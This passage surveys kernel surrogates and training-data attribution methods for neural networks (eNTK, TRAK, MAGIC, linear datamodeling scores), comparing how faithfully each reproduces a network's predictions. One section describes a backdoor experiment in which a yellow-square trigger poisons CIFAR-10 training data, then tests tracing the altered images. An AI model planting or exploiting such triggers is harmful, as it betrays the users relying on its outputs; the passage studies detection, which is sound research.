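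The score was the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Lin used half of the passages to choose the best direction for each feature and the other half to score it. The kernel scored higher than PCA on all 14 features except the third person, where PCA was slightly better. The kernel scored 0.994 for nouns, compared with 0.964 for PCA, and 0.799 for plurals, compared with 0.718.

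The test may favour the kernel, because the labels describe the model's own prediction and the kernel comes from gradients of the model's output. It shows that the eNTK contains information about what the model is about to predict, but not necessarily about the intermediate steps. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, since no experiment changed one of these directions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Lin did not fit a surrogate to Gemma, so the results don't show how well a kernel machine would reproduce Gemma's predictions.

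### Which networks lack tests

The largest network for which Engel and colleagues measured output agreement was BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. Its task had two classes, and the tasks for their other networks had at most ten. None of these studies measures how closely a fitted kernel surrogate follows the individual outputs of a network with billions of parameters. In their experiments with language models, Qadeer and colleagues compared last-layer classifiers with fine-tuned models only on accuracy.

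Next-token prediction is also untested. Even a small language model such as Gemma-3-270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, and a $\tau$ computed only on the correct token would not measure agreement on the others.

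## Tests that change the inputs or the training data

A surrogate that agrees with its network on ordinary test inputs may still fail on unusual ones, or respond differently from the network when the training data change. This matters for data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples that led to the network's prediction, because a surrogate's attributions can depend on choices unrelated to the network.

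### Different attributions from the same predictions

A kernel surrogate assigns training example $i$ a credit of $W_{c,i}K(x,x_i)+b_c/N$, which is its weighted similarity plus an equal share of the constant. Dividing the constant equally is only a convention. The weights are a bigger problem, because different weights can give the same predictions but different credits.

Suppose two training examples are identical. Their kernel values with any input $x$ are then equal, so the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) all give the same prediction everywhere. Comparing outputs therefore can't distinguish these surrogates, even though the first gives all the credit to one example, the second gives it all to the other, and the third gives them large, opposing contributions.

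Even when no two training examples are identical, their feature vectors may have a weighted sum of zero, $\sum_iv_i\phi(x_i)=0$, with some $v_i$ nonzero. Adding each $v_i$ to the weight on $x_i$ then changes the attributions but no prediction. For the projected pNTK with 50,000 training examples, there are at least 39,760 linearly independent choices of $v$.

A fitting procedure picks one solution, but the attributions then depend on its settings. Ridge regression gives identical examples equal weights if they have the same label. Suppose instead that two identical examples have labels 1 and 0, and that all kernel values are 1. Reducing the penalty $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 changes their weights from 5.24 and −4.76 to 50.2 and −49.8. Their contributions grow almost tenfold, but the prediction only changes from 0.48 to 0.50.

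Engel and colleagues plotted how much every CIFAR-10 training image contributed to their surrogates' class scores for individual test images, grouping the training images by class. Each group's mean contribution was always within the middle half of the group's values, so a few extreme images did not determine the total. Even the highest-ranked images contributed little compared with the rest combined. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing someone only the top few images can be misleading.

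They suggest that cosine normalization causes this spread, because the middle half of the contributions covered a much narrower range without it. The fit could also contribute. For two identical examples, a penalty on squared weights is smaller for weights of (0.5, 0.5) than for (1, 0), while a penalty on absolute weights is the same for both. The spread is therefore a property of the surrogate and doesn't show that the network itself depends on thousands of examples for each prediction.

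### Agreement on altered images

To test surrogates on a second kind of input, Engel and colleagues trained a 21-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after altering a tenth of the training images. They added a yellow square to each of these images and changed the image's label to one chosen class. The network learned to associate the square with that class, so adding the square to a test image made it predict that class.

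They then fitted a surrogate with each of six kernels and compared each surrogate with the network on the normal test images and on copies with the square. Accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

| Kernel | $\tau$, clean | $\tau$, altered | Accuracy gap, clean | Accuracy gap, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Unnormalized trNTK | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
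| Projected trNTK | 0.565 | 0.418 | +0.09 | +1.3 |
| Projected pNTK | 0.554 | 0.665 | +0.07 | −1.3 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.430 | 0.261 | −2.73 | −13.98 |
| CK | 0.552 | 0.454 | −3.50 | −81.25 |

The trNTK agrees best with the network on clean images, but its $\tau$ falls from 0.64 to 0.57 on altered ones. The projected pNTK's $\tau$ rises from 0.55 to 0.67, the highest of any kernel on altered images. However, the projected pNTK has a larger accuracy gap than the trNTK, and all the results come from one network, so they don't show which kernel would do better on another.

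The CK surrogate largely fails on the altered images, where its accuracy is 81 points below the network's. Because the square tricks the network, a gap this large is possible only if accuracy counts the attacker's class as correct. The network must therefore predict the attacker's class, and the surrogate a different one, on at least 81 percent of the altered images. Rank correlation alone would not reveal this failure, because the CK's $\tau$ of 0.45 is higher than that of the projected trNTK, whose accuracy is within 1.3 points of the network's.

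The network predicts the attacker's class from the same last-hidden-layer activations that the surrogate uses, so those activations contain the necessary information. The surrogate must have lost it through normalization, the fit to the labels or an error in the code.

The altered images also resemble the training data, because thousands of training images had the same square. The experiment therefore tests whether a surrogate reproduces two behaviours that the network learned, not how it behaves on inputs unlike the training data. Adversarial attacks use the network's gradients to find small input changes that cause mistakes. Engel and colleagues report that support vector machine surrogates did not reproduce the network's behaviour under these attacks, and they expect their own surrogates to have the same limitation.

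### Tracing altered images to their source

Engel and colleagues also used the kernels to detect altered test images. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With every kernel except the CK, at least 99.7 percent of the flagged images were altered (precision), and the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the altered images (recall).

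For the CK, the paper gives a precision of 1.65 percent and a recall of 50.61 percent. These figures can't both be right. The test used one altered copy of each clean image, so a method that flagged half of the altered images would have a precision of about 34 percent even if it also flagged every clean image. The paper may have swapped the two figures. In that case the CK flagged 1.65 percent of the altered images and almost as many clean ones, so it did no better than guessing.

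Success at this task is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the test uses only the kernel values, not the surrogate's weights. The unnormalized trNTK traced the altered images almost perfectly, although its surrogate had a $\tau$ of only 0.125 on them. The CK failed at this task, but not every similar method does. In the backdoor experiment of *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, similarity of last-layer activations traced almost all the altered images.

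### Predicting the effect of retraining

A stricter test removes training examples, retrains the network and checks whether the attributions predicted the change. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the most common version, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and train new networks on each. If $s_i(x)$ is the attribution score of training example $i$, the predicted output for a subset $S'$ is the sum of its members' scores:

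$$g(x,S')=\sum_{i\in S'}s_i(x).$$

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' outputs at $x$, averaged over many test inputs. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, so it measures only how well the scores put the subsets in the right order.

The same paper presents TRAK, an attribution method that uses a kernel from the trained network. It has five steps:

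1. Take the output $f=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and replace the network with its linear expansion around the final parameters. The cross-entropy loss equals $\ln(1+e^{-f})$, so training the linear model is a logistic regression with the tangent features as inputs.
2. Shorten the tangent features by random projection. This gives a feature vector $\phi(x)$ for each input, and the matrix $\Phi$ contains the vectors of all the training examples.
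3. Estimate how much the output at $x$ would change without each training example. For logistic regression, one step of Newton's method gives a standard estimate. Park and colleagues drop two factors that made little difference and use
$$s_i(x)=\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,(1-p_i).$$
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results. (The method averages the factors $1-p_i$ separately from the rest of the formula.)
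5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it would change sign. Park and colleagues choose the amount that gives the highest LDS on the networks they have already trained.

Each score in step 3 is a similarity multiplied by a weight, as in a kernel surrogate, and the weight $1-p_i$ also appears in representer points. But TRAK doesn't fit the weights, and its scores estimate changes in the output instead of adding up to the output, which determines how duplicates share credit. If two identical examples each have a single feature equal to 1, then $\Phi^\top\Phi=2$, and each gets half the score that one would get alone.

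Step 5 assumes that most examples have no effect on a given prediction, which seems to conflict with Engel and colleagues' finding. Park and colleagues took the assumption from earlier work on datamodels. To build a datamodel, researchers train networks on thousands of random subsets of the training data, then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were present. The fit penalizes the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. So the way researchers fitted the weights partly explains why datamodels use few examples and Engel and colleagues' surrogates use many.

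### How well TRAK predicts retraining

Park and colleagues tested TRAK with 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data, and averaged the outputs of five networks trained on each subset. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 using 100 independently trained networks, and 0.329 using 100 checkpoints from only five training runs. Across their image and language tasks, it matched datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

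An LDS of 0.355 is modest. If predictions and outcomes are jointly normal, TRAK puts about 62 percent of pairs of subsets in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. TRAK and the datamodels predict retraining about equally well, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.26, so here too the individual attributions remain uncertain.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test. Networks trained on the same data differ because of random initialization and the order of the examples, and no attribution score can predict those differences. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise. If its variance is $\lambda$ times the variance due to the choice of data, averaging $R$ networks per subset reduces the measured Pearson correlation from $\rho$ to

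$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was 3.43 for the median test image, so even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with five networks per subset and 0.48 with one. If the same ratio held in Park and colleagues' experiment, TRAK's correlation of 0.355 would be about 0.46 without the noise. For BERT on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, so noise lowers the correlation much less there.

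Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from two or more networks per subset. With two networks per subset, they could reproduce the usual five-network score using 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. They also removed a bias that comes from using few subsets, and 32 subsets were then as informative as 96. Their data were close enough to a joint normal distribution to support converting between the two kinds of correlation.

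Removing chosen training examples shows more clearly than removing random ones that TRAK finds data that affect a model's predictions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5-small on short texts that state facts, then retrained it without some of them. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the affected questions by 34 percent. Removing the texts that stated the answers lowered it by only 12 percent, so the model must also have learned the answers from other texts.

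*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* includes a similar test on images. The researchers removed the highest-ranked training images of the same class as a test image, retrained the network and checked whether it now misclassified the test image. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did about as well as the paper's own methods, but in the backdoor experiment it found 0.9 percent of the altered images, no better than the 1.1 percent for random selection. A method can therefore do well on a removal test and poorly at tracing altered images, or the reverse. One possible reason for TRAK's poor result is the factor $1-p_i$, which gives almost no weight to altered images that the network has fitted confidently.

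### Following a single training run

TRAK predicts the average output of newly trained networks. Explaining one particular network requires knowing what it would have done if the data had been different but the initialization and the order of the examples had stayed the same. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates this by differentiating through the whole training run.

They give each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. The final output is then a function $F(w)$, and its first-order approximation around normal training is

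$$F(w)\approx F(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1).$$

The derivatives are called the influence function. Most methods approximate them from the final network, but MAGIC computes them exactly. It starts from the final output and works backwards through the training steps, adding up the effect of each $w_i$ at every step. The total includes how an early change in the data alters all later gradients, an effect that the path formulas in Domingos's theorem leave out.

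When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and the influence-function method EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, wrote their own version of MAGIC and tested it with 400 retrainings of GPT-2:

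| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from the training run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final network | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final network, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable with TRAK's 0.355, which came from removing half of the data and averaging over random seeds. But they weaken the case for attributions from a kernel at the final weights, because in these tests, methods that used only the final network captured a small part of how a particular training run responds to missing data.

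MAGIC's linear approximation gets worse as more training data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), its LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.909 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.778 with 5 percent removed. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which often means changing the usual training procedure. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that the scores describe only the run they come from, so a different random seed may rank the data differently.

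Each test input requires its own backward pass through training, which takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the network. This took about 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image on an A100 GPU. The total compute therefore grows with the number of test inputs, whereas TRAK's hardly changes. The 2026 paper on sketched metadifferentiation approximates the scores for up to 1,000 test images with fewer backward passes. Its method beat the alternatives when it used at least one pass for every five test images.

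### Kernels that compare choices of training data

All these scores rely on the assumption that the effect of removing several examples is the sum of their separate effects, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a network's loss is 1 if exactly one of two datasets is in the training data, and 0 if both or neither are. The best additive prediction is 0.5 in all four cases, so it can't distinguish between them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem in a task with twelve groups of training data. A nonlinear model's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.164 with the retraining results, but reducing the model to one score per group lowered the correlation to 0.031.

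A kernel machine can represent these interactions if its input is the choice of training data. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* describes each choice among $K$ tasks by a vector $s$ of zeros and ones. It compares two choices with the Gaussian kernel

$$k(s,s')=\exp(-\gamma\|s-s'\|^2),$$

where the squared distance is simply the number of tasks on which the choices differ. With $\gamma=0.1$, two choices that differ on five tasks have a similarity of about 0.61. The researchers draw $m$ random choices, find the test loss $F(s)$ for each and fit the kernel machine by ridge regression. The result predicts the test loss for any other choice.

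This surrogate shares little with Engel and colleagues' except the mathematics. Each of its weights corresponds to a sampled choice of data, so the weights don't directly show how much each task matters. To score a task, the researchers average the surrogate's predictions over random choices of data that include that task. The surrogate predicts performance on a fixed target, so the researchers must refit it for each new target.

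Training a network for every sampled choice would take a lot of compute. The researchers instead expand the network to first order around its initial or pretrained parameters and compute all the gradients once. They can then estimate the result for a new choice in seconds by fitting a logistic regression on randomly projected gradients. The average error of the expansion was 1.0 percent of the output on CIFAR-10, 2.4 percent on modular arithmetic and about 0.5 percent on the other two kinds of task. These percentages may make the expansion look more accurate than it is. If training changes an output from 10 to 10.2 and the expansion gives 10.1, the error is about 1 percent of the output but half of the change.

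The next table compares the kernel surrogate with TRAK and a linear surrogate, using the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. The two Qwen3-8B tasks vary the examples in the language model's prompt, not its training data.

| Task | TRAK | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic formula | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
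| Film reviews (Qwen3-8B) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flips (Qwen3-8B) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Robot control | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel surrogate did best on every task, and in the data-selection experiments it and the linear surrogate each took about one or two minutes to run. Its lead over the linear surrogate on modular addition is uncertain, because its standard deviation over five runs was 0.12, as large as the lead. The gain on robot control was small, probably because the tasks' effects there are close to additive.

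*Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to examples with several kinds of data, such as a satellite image and traffic statistics for the same road. A choice of training data also specifies which parts of each example to keep. The kernel compares two choices by multiplying two similarities. One measures how closely their sets of examples match, and the other measures how closely the kept parts match in the examples they share. Suppose one choice keeps three examples whole, while another drops the third example and the image from the first. The kernel value is then $e^{-\gamma_1}\cdot e^{-\gamma_2}$, with one factor for the missing example and one for the missing image.

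They also use a first-order expansion to avoid retraining, this time expanding around a network trained on all the data. The score for one part of one example is the predicted loss without that part minus the predicted loss with it, so a positive score means that the part helps. The score depends on what else is in the training data, a dependence that an additive score can't represent.

The rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.70 on accident prediction in six US states, compared with 0.24 to 0.58 for linear surrogates and 0.12 to 0.26 for TRAK. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.73 on six other tasks with text, images and sound. Zhang and colleagues then trained new networks on all the other data and only the 20 percent of images with the best scores. These networks were on average 1.5 percentage points more accurate on the accident data than networks trained on the best competing selection, and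 2.3 points more accurate on the other tasks.
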